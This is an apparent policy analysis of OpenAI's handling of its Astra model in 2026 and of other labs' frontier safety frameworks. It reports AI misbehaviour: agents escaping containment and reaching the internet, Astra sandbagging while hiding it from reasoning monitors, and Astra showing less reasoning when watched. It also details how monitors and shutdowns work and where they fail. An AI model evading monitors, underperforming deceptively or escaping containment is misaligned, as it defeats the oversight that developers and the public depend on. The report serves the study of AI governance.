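| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Working out how programs function without their source code (best of four attempts) | 68.7% | 99.2% |
| Breaking into software of the kinds OpenAI uses to contain its models | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
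| Finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| Long attacks with many steps (solved at least once) | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

Astra also scored 100% on a public benchmark of 41 known flaws in browser software, but OpenAI warned that the model might have seen some of the answers in training. In one task, it failed to use the flaw it had been given and succeeded by using another it recalled. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 serious flaws that became public only after Astra's training data ended. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found two flaws that nobody had reported.

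The evidence closest to the definition of Critical came from tests by OpenAI's experts. They gave Astra a goal, the source code and standard research tools, then watched for safety problems without offering ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had broken through the defences of a widely used browser. The experts found that this copy lacked some of the protections in the public release, so they asked Astra to try the official version. It succeeded in another 12 hours. Astra also took full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

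This is strong evidence of a dangerous model, but the definition refers to "many" hardened systems. OpenAI's published account of the expert tests describes success against one browser and one operating system. In Irregular's tests, Astra broke into browsers, phones and cloud databases, but it did not break into any fully hardened target and solved none of the seven hardest challenges. A company determined to avoid the finding could have argued that these results did not amount to "many".

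OpenAI made the finding anyway, which counts against the suspicion that a developer will always use a vague threshold to avoid declaring that a model has crossed it. But OpenAI gave up little by making the finding on 1 September, because it declared the safeguards sufficient in the same announcement. Its decision of 7 August is better evidence of good faith, because it accepted delays when a Critical finding was still only a possibility.

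### The evidence for the safeguards

OpenAI had to guard against criminals using Astra to attack hardened systems and against Astra attacking something nobody had asked it to attack.

Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Attacker models had written the prompts to defeat earlier OpenAI models, so Sol was at a disadvantage. To check that Astra had not merely learned to recognise familiar attacks, OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacker model it had not used in training.

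A refusal rate of 91.5% means about one attempt in twelve gets through. If attempts were independent, eight of them would give someone a roughly even chance of at least one success. Refusals alone would therefore be inadequate protection, but OpenAI also screens ordinary users' conversations with classifiers, which the test left out, and restricts or bans suspicious accounts. Four outside companies attacked the full set of safeguards and found no jailbreak serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI's automated search, which had access to Astra's private reasoning and the safeguards' internal rules, found new jailbreaks that got help with developing exploits. The company said it had put mitigations in place and was still testing them.

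Much of the protection comes from restricting access. With standard access, Astra completed 2.4% of tasks that involved writing a demonstration exploit, compared with 92% under the Daybreak Blue programme. Vetting the people in that programme is therefore one of the most important safeguards. OpenAI kept some limits even for them, and in a broader test of advanced requests, Astra fully completed only 3.5%.

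To assess the danger that Astra might act on its own, OpenAI relied first on the model's behaviour. It built a test with an extremely hard task on which the model could cheat by attacking nearby systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. When OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 of its own coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol.

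The critic of the 2025 framework had warned that evidence of this kind could miss a harmful model if it misbehaved very rarely or only when it was no longer being tested. There is no evidence that Astra did either, but in a set of simulated coding tasks, its written reasoning showed signs of awareness of being tested in 8.83% of cases, compared with 2.56% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On 9 September OpenAI added a caution to the system card that an absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable in every setting.

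OpenAI's second protection is a monitor that reads Astra's reasoning and actions and can stop the model's work. The monitor runs alongside the model, so a harmful action can happen before the monitor intervenes. OpenAI does not use the monitor on one of its older programming interfaces, where Astra cannot reason and use tools at the same time. In some other cases, the monitor can raise an alert but cannot pause the conversation.

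This protection also became less dependable with Astra. OpenAI admitted that Astra's monitorability, meaning how well an observer can tell from a model's reasoning what it is doing, had fallen since GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra often writes down less of its reasoning and has much more control over what it writes. When OpenAI told models to follow a rule in their private reasoning, Astra complied in 60.9% of cases of moderate length, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The UK's AI Security Institute also found a large increase in this control. It warned that Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitoring, although it had not tested whether Astra could do so.

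OpenAI did run such tests. When it told the models to underperform and hide it, a monitor that read only their reasoning caught GPT-5.6 Sol nearly every time and Astra less than 11% of the time. Monitors that also saw the models' actions were much better at catching sabotage, and in one test they caught every attack Astra carried out. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide the long reasoning a complicated plot would need. Most of the monitoring failures occurred when testers had told the model to evade the monitor, though in one test Astra revealed less of its reasoning once it learned that a monitor was reading it.

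OpenAI concluded that better behaviour outweighed poorer visibility into the model's reasoning. That may be right, but staff partly rely on a model's reasoning to judge whether its good behaviour is genuine. The company said it would not accept a further decline in visibility "beyond a limit" without new ways of showing that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations. It did not say what the limit was, so it responded to a problem with its first Critical model by deferring another definition.

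### Did OpenAI halt?

The case that OpenAI honoured the clause starts from the clause's purpose, which is to stop a company from making a dangerous model more capable while someone could steal it or it could do damage unsupervised. OpenAI acted before it was sure that Astra was Critical, and it halted work that lacked the new protections until that work complied. The clause also calls on OpenAI to specify safeguards. OpenAI did so for internal work in the August security requirements, and for the release in an internal report to the advisory group. On this reading, the development that continued no longer needed to be halted.

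A defender could argue, more legalistically, that the halt applies only to a model that has reached Critical. On this argument, no halt was due, because until 1 September OpenAI had found only that Astra might have reached it, and by the time OpenAI made the formal finding, it had specified the safeguards. The wording allows this argument, but it would make the clause nearly worthless, because a developer that chooses when to make the finding could always wait until its safeguards were ready. The argument also fits badly with section 4.4, where OpenAI called for "extreme caution" with models that were only forecast to reach Critical.

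Critics can reply that OpenAI did not halt Astra's development. By its own account, it delayed "parts" of that development, and the model was on sale four weeks after the first warning. Some of the work in between made Astra safer, and the 2023 version would have allowed that work. But OpenAI has not published a breakdown of what stopped and what continued, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the continued work was safety work.

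They can also argue that OpenAI wrote the standard to fit the model. The company announced the 91.5% refusal rate without saying what rate it had required. If Astra had refused 85%, the public could not have known whether that was a failure. Under section 4.1 of the framework, staff are supposed to identify an "efficacy threshold" for each safeguard, so OpenAI may have had an internal pass mark. A published one would have shown that the company set it before seeing the result.

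Monitorability is the most awkward example. In the 2025 appendix, OpenAI listed reasoning that people can read and trust among its possible safeguards against a misaligned model, and that list covered only the High tier. A Critical standard written at the same time might well have set a minimum for monitorability. Instead, OpenAI weighed Astra's decline in monitorability against the model's other results after it had seen them all.

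The charge that OpenAI was only describing its existing practice is much weaker for internal security. OpenAI's August requirements were plainly stricter than what it had been doing, because it had to put a significant number of its own workloads on hold and use a fifth more computing power on monitoring.

OpenAI therefore served much of the clause's purpose by slowing development and making it safer, but it did not "halt further development," and someone who read that phrase in 2025 would have expected more. In Section 4.4, OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but it announced the rewrite twelve days after it could no longer rule out that one had.

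### The standard OpenAI has not published

OpenAI appears not to have published the rewritten framework by early December 2026. When it designated Astra on 1 September, it linked to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, its announcement of the April 2025 version. Later that month it judged two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, by the same High and Critical levels. By November, OpenAI's *Safety* news page listed a new cybersecurity product, GPT-6 Cyber, and a tool for tracking and stopping AI workloads.

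OpenAI's 1 September announcement contains the closest thing to a Critical standard for cybersecurity. OpenAI wrote that, for models with Astra's level of ability, safeguards must "robustly prevent" criminals from using the models to attack hardened systems, and must rapidly detect and contain harmful actions by the models themselves. These goals are sensible and general enough to cover later models. But OpenAI did not say how reliably safeguards must prevent attacks or how quickly they must contain harmful actions, so another developer could not use the passage to check whether its own model met the standard.

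Two other documents cover some of the same topics. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how its practices fit new laws in California and the European Union. OpenAI said then that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks. In November, *Managing frontier AI risk* described OpenAI's protections at each stage of a model's life: containment during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and defences against misuse and misalignment after release. Much of that would belong in a Critical standard, but OpenAI presented the document as an account of how it manages risk, not as the promised rewrite.

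OpenAI has good reason not to rush a general standard, because it learned a great deal from Astra in a few weeks, and a standard written in July would probably have missed some of it. But the lack of one matters most outside cybersecurity, where the April 2025 clause still applies and OpenAI has even less in place. In September OpenAI was still working out what a Critical model in biology would require. It had held a two-day workshop with 25 scientists and biosecurity specialists, was developing four threat scenarios, and was considering a growing list of safeguards. Astra scored below the provisional Critical marks on all four of OpenAI's current biology tests, so the company has some time. If a later model passes those marks before OpenAI has settled on the safeguards, the published text still requires the company to halt development.

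## OpenAI's training pauses in 2026

OpenAI's halt clause for Critical models accounts for only part of what the company stopped in 2026. OpenAI also paused training twice after its agents got out of their training or testing environments, and it held back its largest planned training run.

| What stopped | How long | What continued | Cause OpenAI gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier models in research clusters, where they could run code or use tools that could reach the internet | From late July; some work returned "fairly quickly", the rest case by case | Runs without such tools | The Hugging Face breach |
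| Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Two weeks, apparently over by 18 August | Other research | The breach, and early evidence that Astra might be Critical |
| The largest planned reinforcement learning run | Still on hold on 18 August, restarted by 1 September | Smaller training runs and evaluations | The same |
| Astra and cybersecurity work that fell short of new security rules | From 7 August, case by case | Work that met the rules | Astra might be Critical |
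| Training, evaluation and tool use of the most capable models | At most 11 days, ending on 1 October | Work on less capable models | A research model had reached the internet |

### The summer slowdown

Reinforcement learning can reward cheating as well as honest success. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the breach mainly to one internal research model. Complex cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to that model, and further training had reinforced it. Better network security would not have stopped the cheating, so OpenAI had a reason to stop training as well as testing.

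OpenAI had also recently restarted work too early. In early July, it repaired a system that its agents had overloaded, then resumed its cybersecurity tests. The agents were back on the internet by 8 July, the date OpenAI gives for the end of the repair. One of its teams had seen agents reach the internet in late May, but the leaders handling the July outage did not understand how the agents were working together.

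OpenAI reported on 18 August that during the two-week pause, staff strengthened the research environments, attacked them to look for weaknesses, and extended monitoring to more of the work. OpenAI did not say that it had stopped pre-training, the earlier stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. Fortune reported that other research and OpenAI's customer products continued.

OpenAI held back its largest planned run for longer, though it has not said when the hold began. If it began when OpenAI linked its agents to the breach on 20 July, it lasted at most six weeks. On 18 August the company said it was using smaller runs to study the models' behaviour, check its safeguards and "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding". It did not say how much evidence would be enough, so when the run restarted, outsiders could not tell how demanding a test the models had passed.

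The conditions for resuming the rest of the paused work were more concrete. Code written by a model had to run in stronger isolation, and breaking into one part of the system could no longer be enough to reach the internet. OpenAI moved safety and alignment research to the new environments first so it could resume sooner.

### The cost of monitoring

Before the breach, OpenAI mainly monitored models in internal use and frontier reinforcement learning runs, and did not monitor every run in which a model used tools. In August it extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and to every use of Astra with tools.

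In the new system, detectors inspect a model's internal activity at each token, the small unit of text it produces at each step. They pass anything suspicious to larger automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any available reasoning. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If the alert suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Even if OpenAI meets both targets, an agent could misbehave for about an hour.

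OpenAI estimated that monitoring required roughly 20% of the computing used to run the monitored models, with wide variation between workloads. The increase in the company's total computing would be smaller, about 6% if monitored work made up 30% of the total. OpenAI did not say how much money the security work cost or how many days of delay it caused.

### Whether the framework required the August pauses

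The halt clause fits the restrictions on Astra but does not explain the two-week pause. OpenAI's wording suggests that the two weeks were over by 18 August. If so, the pause began by 4 August, before the determination that Astra might be Critical, which OpenAI's post of 18 August dates to 7 August. The pause also covered OpenAI's latest models for release in general, whereas the clause applies to a particular model that has reached the threshold.

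The breach better explains why OpenAI delayed its frontier runs. OpenAI told reporters on 18 August that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but eight days later it listed the delay among its responses to the breach. The Preparedness Framework does not make a security incident a reason to stop training. OpenAI seems to have recognised this gap, since it said in August that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework".

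The largest run is harder to classify because OpenAI did not say which model it was for. If it was meant to produce a stronger version of Astra, the halt clause might have covered it, depending on whether "further development" includes a model's successors.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* was unlikely to fill the gap. It covers released models and, "in some cases", models used internally that might circumvent oversight. It does not clearly cover models still in training.

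### The September pause

On 20 September, a research model in training got through a gap in OpenAI's network restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. Monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later, but the automatic shutdown then failed. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the run continued for another two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand.

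In its safety case for the run, OpenAI had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any successful attempt. The model did reach the internet, and monitoring detected it, but detection did little good while the model could continue.

OpenAI dated the pause from 20 September to 1 October in its November account of how it manages risk. The full pause was shorter, because OpenAI first stopped the affected run and "subsequently decided" to pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to the incident report quoted by IANS. The news was public by 27 September, so the full pause lasted between four and eleven days.

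OpenAI decided that it would restart only after confirming that it had closed the gap and attacking the system again to look for others. It also abandoned the run that had produced the escape and planned to train that model from scratch with better alignment methods.

The second condition proved worthwhile. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes how the company used its strongest models to attack its defences. The models found ways out of hardened virtual machines, new routes to the internet, and ways for agents on separate tasks to communicate. OpenAI moved frontier training offline, and KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reported that reinforcement learning and internal use had resumed. But OpenAI published its detailed account three weeks after the restart, too late for outsiders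 to question whether it had met its own conditions.

OpenAI justified this pause by citing the failure of its safety case, not a capability threshold. The framework may still have been relevant, because it requires a Critical model to have sufficient safeguards throughout development, and OpenAI had placed Astra at that level by September. If the escaped model was as good at hacking as Astra, training it with a known gap in its safeguards would have been hard to reconcile with that rule. On this reading, the framework required OpenAI to stop training the model until it repaired the gap, but did not require the extra round of testing.

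### What a run must now show

OpenAI published guidelines for training safety cases on 28 September, while the pause was still in force. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* states that "structured safety documentation should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The halt clause lets OpenAI keep training until it finds that a model has reached Critical, whereas the guidelines require the team running the training to make an argument for safety whether or not anyone has made such a finding.

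The argument has three parts, according to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn:

- **Alignment:** staff and automated tools review the training data and repair tasks that reward cheating. They also track whether the model recognises tests and changes its behaviour.
- **Containment:** several layers of security surround the model, and testers keep attacking them. OpenAI stores records of what its agents did in a form that nobody can alter.
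- **Monitoring:** the system must catch nearly all known kinds of misbehaviour. Training pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time.

A colleague who did not help write the case then writes a dissent, looking for weaknesses in the argument and estimating the risk separately. The training team must answer the dissent. The reviewers include a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any of them can veto the run. If a new problem, such as a security flaw, undermines the case, OpenAI must be ready to pause every run that depends on that case.

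The vetoes are a real change from the Preparedness Framework, under which the chief executive can overrule the Safety Advisory Group. The head of safety could stop a run even if everyone else wanted to continue. But everyone with a veto works for OpenAI, which loses time whenever they use it. The guidelines give internal oversight bodies access to the safety case and call for auditors to have enough access to check it, but neither gets a veto.

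The rule on alerts might not have stopped the September run. A person acknowledged that alert within three minutes, so a shutdown that depends on nobody responding would not have started. OpenAI addressed the actual failure more directly in November, when it described a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order, though someone still has to give the order.

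The November account also set out reviews that a model must pass, one before it moves from research to use by staff and another before release. The first fills a gap in the April 2025 framework, which let staff use a model at the High level before its misuse safeguards were ready.

OpenAI has said more about what a safety case should contain than about how convincing it must be. It called such cases an "aspirational north star" and said it was still working on a framework to codify the practices. The September guidelines call for a high detection rate and a deadline for answering alerts, but 卜's account gives no number for either. A reviewer who estimates a 1% chance of another escape has no published limit to compare that estimate with.

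The alignment part is especially hard to judge. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argued that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training has taught the models to behave well or to pass the tests. Cotra thought it was premature to talk about auditing safety cases when companies made few claims an auditor could disprove. Containment is easier to audit because testers can demonstrate specific flaws.

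By 1 December OpenAI had proposed that developers across the industry pass safety checks before going beyond agreed levels of capability. It wanted the first check to cover how well people can monitor a model, which had declined in Astra. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an analysis by the website ai-today.org, noted that the proposal did not specify the threshold or how to pass the check.

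### A costly stop or a short repair

Fortune described the August slowdown as the first time OpenAI had paused any part of AI development over safety. The argument for taking the pauses seriously is that OpenAI mostly made them without a clause requiring it to. It delayed its largest training run, and in September it stopped work across its most capable models and abandoned a training run. OpenAI later said that pausing had hurt its competitive position.

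Sceptics can answer that any company takes a system offline after a break-in. The two-week pause and the September pause lasted at most 25 days in total. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every four months, a 25-day delay makes that length about 13% shorter than it would otherwise be. The actual loss was probably smaller, because much of OpenAI's research continued. The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* said on 7 August that the real test was whether the slowdown would hold under commercial pressure, and OpenAI released Astra 27 days later.

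The sceptics are right that the pauses were short. OpenAI's engineers knew how to make most of the repairs, so the company could expect to resume within weeks. A pause commitment matters most when nobody knows how to make a model safe and the stop might last for years, and neither pause was close to that situation. The delayed run is the best evidence against the sceptics, because OpenAI was waiting for signs that its models were aligned, which engineers cannot produce on a schedule. But OpenAI found enough of these signs within six weeks, by a standard it has not published.

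Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, did not join its August pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's position that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require such a pause. Nine days earlier, Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) had reported evidence against this position. The UK's AI Security Institute had recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by the two companies' models during cybersecurity tests. Most of the activity came from Anthropic's Mythos 5, and only two actions involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. By 25 September, according to Cotra, Anthropic had also reported slowing its reinforcement learning to improve safety.

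## The top tier at Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Amazon

Anthropic and OpenAI put off describing the safeguards for their top tiers. Google, Meta, xAI, Amazon and Microsoft also have frameworks, but none published a full safeguard standard for its most dangerous models. All five signed the Seoul commitments, which covered both development and deployment, but most repeated the deployment promise more clearly than the development one.

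### Google DeepMind

Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published on 17 April 2026, sets one Critical Capability Level (CCL) each for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, and two for AI research. It labels all five "level 1" and defines no level 2 for any of them. Google recommends the strongest security for the CCL covering models that can fully automate the work of its AI research teams, which makes it the highest of the five by that measure.

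Google takes its security levels from RAND's scale. For the three misuse CCLs it recommends "Security Level 2+", which is the second level with extra protection against employees and well-resourced non-state attackers. It recommends level 3 for a model that has substantially accelerated AI progress, and level 4 for one that can automate a research team. Google warns that anyone who stole such a model and had enough computing power could soon reach much more powerful capabilities. Google describes level 4 in one footnote, where it mentions isolating the weights, securing data centres better and leaving attackers fewer ways in.

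Google accepts that states might want to steal a model that is very good at cyberattacks. It still recommends only level 2+ security for such a model, because defenders could automate their work too and higher security would slow innovation. The argument about defenders is weaker if nobody notices the theft, since they would not know to prepare.

Google allows itself to wait until a model reaches a threshold before choosing specific protections, and it does this for every threshold, not only the highest. It explains that it cannot always anticipate what models beyond the current frontier will need. Instead of listing protections, Google describes a procedure in which staff build safeguards, test them and estimate the remaining risk. For a model over a CCL, they also write a safety case. An "appropriate governance function", which Google does not identify, then decides whether the risk is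 acceptable.

Google promises to withhold a model from outside users until that decision, but does not say that it would ever stop training. The closest it comes is a condition that a model over a CCL is acceptable "for further development or deployment" only if its security is adequate, which suggests, without stating, that development would otherwise stop. Google requires safeguards against misuse only for external release. This distinction between security and misuse safeguards follows METR's original reasoning about theft and misuse.

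Google can also easily satisfy the security condition without reaching the recommended level. It can find its security adequate because it matches what other developers apply to similar models, or decide that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks. If two developers each secured a research-automating model at level 2+, each could cite the other as its reason for not reaching level 4. Google can also count rivals' weak protections against misuse in favour of a release, because its own model would then add little risk. Unlike OpenAI, Google does not have to announce publicly that it has done so.

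Google writes that its recommended security levels are "of limited social utility" unless the whole field applies them, and that the field as a whole "must" adopt level 4. Anthropic had used much the same argument two months earlier to justify dropping its pause commitment. Google had committed to less than Anthropic, because it had phrased its security levels as advice to the field.

#### Misaligned models

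In version 3.1, Google added a second kind of threshold, the Tracked Capability Level (TCL), for harm that would be significant but not severe. Google's threshold for misaligned models is a TCL. A model reaches it when it is so good at working out its situation and getting around basic oversight that Google "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control".

Google then assesses the risk periodically, including the risk from using the model internally for sensitive work such as building security systems or automating AI research. If it finds the risk from internal use unacceptable, it adds safeguards such as monitoring the model's written reasoning. It can also accept the model if it judges the model very unlikely to have dangerous tendencies. At this threshold, Google recommends no particular security level, requires no safety case, and does not make safeguards against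 misalignment a condition for further development.

Google oddly puts a threshold about losing human control in the tier for less-than-severe harm. It says misalignment only begins to be a risk at this point and becomes severe at the CCLs for AI research, where stronger measures apply. But a model can be stealthy without being very good at AI research. OpenAI's Astra, for example, could hide deliberate underperformance from some monitors but was below OpenAI's High threshold for AI research.

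The timing of Google's assessments is another weakness. Google commits to a full assessment against its thresholds before a model's first external release, but a model that automated AI research would start doing so inside the company. Google can also catch this by monitoring its own rate of progress for signs that it is near the research CCLs. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomed the TCLs and the higher security standard, but called the new governance section thin and objected that Google still relied on internal judgment.

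#### The Gemini 4 models

Google "aims" to inform governments if a model that has reached a CCL poses an unmitigated material risk, but it does not promise to tell the public when a model reaches one. In practice it publishes more than that. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes separate assessments of the model against the weapons CCL and the weapons TCL, and sections on outside testing and on whether the model recognises tests or deliberately underperforms.

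The report also describes Fairwind, a programme that gives trusted users access. Google used it for a later model, Gemini 4 Carbon, which scored 88.2% on the cybersecurity benchmark SEC-bench Pro. Kovacs (2026) reported in *Google Touts Powerful Cybersecurity Capabilities in Gemini 4 Carbon Model* that Google had given vetted cyber defenders access first. Twelve days later, Kovacs (2026) reported in *Google Widens Gemini 4 Carbon Access After AI Agents Verify Signal Code* that Google had opened the model to paying developers and businesses. A staged release would fit Google's procedure for a model over the cyber CCL, but Google can also stage the release of a model below it, so the restriction does not show whether Carbon crossed the threshold.

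### Meta

In 2025 Meta had one of the plainest stop clauses in the industry. Its framework said that if a model reached the critical threshold and Meta could not mitigate the risk, "we will stop development". On 7 April 2026 Meta replaced that framework with its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which it called "more rigorous" in its announcement, *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). Meta kept the sentence containing the stop clause but removed the words about stopping. According to the change log, the response to Critical went from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations", and the response to High from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations".

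Meta's policy changed less than the new labels suggest. The old version required Meta to stop development only if it could not mitigate a model's risks. Under the new version, Meta will continue developing a Critical model only if it has "defined, implemented and validated" safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate or lower. Neither version lets Meta continue developing a model that nobody can make safe. The new one arguably sets a higher burden of proof, because Meta has to show that its safeguards work before it continues. Meta also made its thresholds easier to reach. A model once had to "uniquely enable" a route to catastrophe, and now it is generally enough that it could "substantially contribute" to one.

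Meta writes that the access restrictions needed to protect a Critical model are "functionally incompatible with continued active development", because development requires more staff to work with the model. The most natural reading is that Meta would restrict access to the model and pause its development until the safeguards are ready.

Other parts of the document support a looser reading. In its table of thresholds, Meta asks only that catastrophic risks from further development be "within acceptable levels", without defining them. It promises to protect a Critical model's weights only as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable", but attaches no such limit to the High tier, so the security promise is weaker for the more dangerous model. Two Meta employees, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk, assign the thresholds.

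The lower tiers are much more detailed than the top one:

- **Cybersecurity:** a model stays at moderate or lower if it scores below 75% in every category of simple hacking challenges, with ten attempts at each. If the challenges were equally hard and the attempts independent, a model that succeeded 13% of the time would reach that mark, so the test is sensitive. A model that reaches it counts as High until harder tests are complete, and Meta does not deploy it in the meantime.
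- **Biological weapons:** as an illustration, Meta would want a model to refuse or safely answer at least 80% of the requests on a test called BioTIER, and 40% when testers use typical jailbreaks. A model could therefore pass while more than half of the attacks succeeded.
- **Acceleration of AI research:** Meta would consider progress substantially faster if models mastered new benchmarks within six months of publication. This would have to happen in several fields, with at least two recent benchmarks in each, within 18 months.

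Unusually, outsiders could apply Meta's test for acceleration without seeing the company's records. The result depends on how hard people make the benchmarks, and the test cannot show that Meta's models caused the speed-up. But it is easier to check than anything Anthropic or OpenAI has published on the subject.

Meta has no comparable score to separate High from Critical. For models that might escape human control, Meta says more threat modelling and safety cases will determine which level applies. It has also left several dangers for later research, including AI that controls physical machinery and AI that breaks out of its containment, as OpenAI's agents did within months.

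### xAI

xAI once had numbers. In its framework of 30 December 2025, xAI (2025) set two conditions for releasing a model. The model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on an internal chemistry and biology test. It also had to be dishonest in fewer than half of the cases on MASK, a benchmark that compares a model's answers under neutral questioning with its answers under pressure to lie.

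Both numbers measured how a model behaved and neither was a capability threshold, so xAI did not have to meet a higher standard as its models became better at biology. The condition on honesty was also very lenient. Still, an outsider could run MASK on a released model and check whether xAI had met its own rule.

Neither number appears in the new version that xAI (2026) brought into effect on 30 June 2026. The company now says it will proceed with developing, releasing or using a model only if it determines that the risks are acceptable. It says it reviews "risk tiers" for each kind of danger and checks whether a model has reached a threshold, but it does not set out the tiers or the thresholds. It may have them in an internal document, but outsiders cannot tell what would make xAI stop.

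The new promise is broader in one respect, because it also covers development. In its survey, METR had found no condition under which xAI would halt development. xAI took much of its new vocabulary from a European Union code of practice, which may explain why the new promise is broader but less detailed.

xAI removed its only numerical limits at a poor time, in the same six months that it came to regard the danger of hacking as real. In December, it reported that outside testers had found its models less capable at hacking than a human professional, and it relied mainly on training them to refuse. By June, it described frontier models as already able to give attackers "meaningful uplift" in developing exploits and planning operations.

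xAI has no competitor clause and hardly needs one, because it can change its view of what is acceptable without changing the text. If a model falls short, its options include limiting some features to trusted users or repeating the assessment.

### Amazon and Microsoft

Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2025) sets one qualitative threshold in each of three areas. A model reaches the weapons threshold if it would let a non-expert reliably produce and use a weapon of mass destruction. It reaches the cyber threshold if it would help a moderately skilled person find valuable new security flaws and automate attacks on them. It reaches the AI research threshold if it could entirely replace human researchers in building models that pose severe risks.

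Amazon promises to withhold any model that crosses one of these thresholds until "appropriate" safeguards are in place, but it does not promise to stop training. A limit on release alone is reasonable for weapons, provided nobody steals the model, because the danger comes from outside users. It makes little sense for AI research, because a model that can replace Amazon's researchers is most useful, and most dangerous, inside Amazon, where a promise about release has no effect.

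The safeguards have the same gap. Amazon gives the same examples of safeguards for all three areas, including filtering the training data, screening requests and answers, and encrypting the weights. Most of its safety measures would stop a customer from extracting dangerous help but would offer less protection against a model running experiments for the company.

Amazon's senior leaders review the safeguards and make the final decision on release. The framework has no competitor clause, but its weapons and cyber thresholds could have a similar effect, because Amazon compares a model's help with "other publicly available research or tools". Amazon does not specify whether those tools include other companies' models. If they do, every capable model a rival releases makes Amazon's thresholds harder to reach. Google avoids this by comparing its models with a world without generative AI.

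Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) also takes into account how much a model adds to existing tools, which explicitly include models whose weights anyone can download. Unlike Amazon's framework, it commits the company to pausing development as well as deployment until its methods have caught up with the risk. Microsoft retained that commitment when it updated the framework in February 2026, the same month Anthropic removed its own commitment to pause.

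Microsoft's top tier, also named Critical, includes models that can fully automate AI research at a fraction of the cost of human labour. The listed response, "Further review and mitigations required", is identical to the one for High. Microsoft says the security practices needed for Critical models are not yet mature, but expects them to include tamper-resistant workstations and physical limits on how fast data can leave the network. It also tracks loss of control and harmful manipulation, but has not set thresholds for either.

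### A general pattern

Anthropic and OpenAI are therefore not the only companies with vague top tiers. All seven companies have left much of the protection for their most dangerous models to be decided later. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a comparison of companies published in July, similarly criticizes missing numerical thresholds and a lack of clarity about who has the authority to decide.

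The pattern fits the innocent explanation that nobody yet knows how to protect such models. If the protections were easy to write down, at least one of seven companies with different businesses would probably have done it. But the companies did not write their frameworks independently. Google's framework links to those of Anthropic and OpenAI and to METR's survey, and Amazon thanks METR for its feedback, so some of the vagueness may have spread from one document to the next.

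The suspicion that developers attach their most demanding commitments to the tiers they define least applies most directly to Microsoft and Meta, which make further development depend on safeguards they have not fully described. It applies less to Amazon and Google. Amazon has no threshold that would restrict training, and Google has only an implied one, so vague definitions do little to spare either company from such restrictions.

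How a company acts while the safeguards are missing matters more than how much of the standard it has written. Microsoft's text shows that an undefined standard need not be a loophole, because the company promises to wait until the methods exist. OpenAI's halt clause does not clearly require that.

| Framework | Highest threshold | Safeguards for it | Promise on training | Promise on release | What allows a looser response |
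|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google (April 2026) | A model that can fully automate the work of a Google AI research team | A security goal (RAND level 4); specific measures left until a model gets there | No stated halt, but further development depends on adequate security | Withhold until Google finds the remaining risk acceptable | Security that matches other developers'; weak protections on rival models (misuse only); benefits of publishing the weights |
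| Meta (April 2026) | Critical: further development could substantially contribute to a catastrophe, or release could uniquely enable one and Meta cannot mitigate the risk | A required result (moderate risk or lower), with few specific measures | Continue only with validated safeguards | Withhold until validated safeguards are in place | Undefined "acceptable levels" of risk; security limited to what is commercially practicable |
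| xAI (June 2026) | None published | General measures for all models | Proceed only if xAI finds the risks acceptable | The same | xAI's own view of what is acceptable |
| Amazon (2025) | One level in each of three areas, including full automation of AI research | Examples of current measures, the same for all three | None | Withhold until appropriate safeguards are in place | Comparison with publicly available tools; senior leaders' judgment |
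| Microsoft (February 2026) | Critical, including full automation of AI research at a fraction of the labour cost | A sketch of likely security measures | Pause if Microsoft cannot sufficiently mitigate a risk | The same | Comparison with existing tools, including open-weight models; executives' judgment |

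## Models withheld or withdrawn from release

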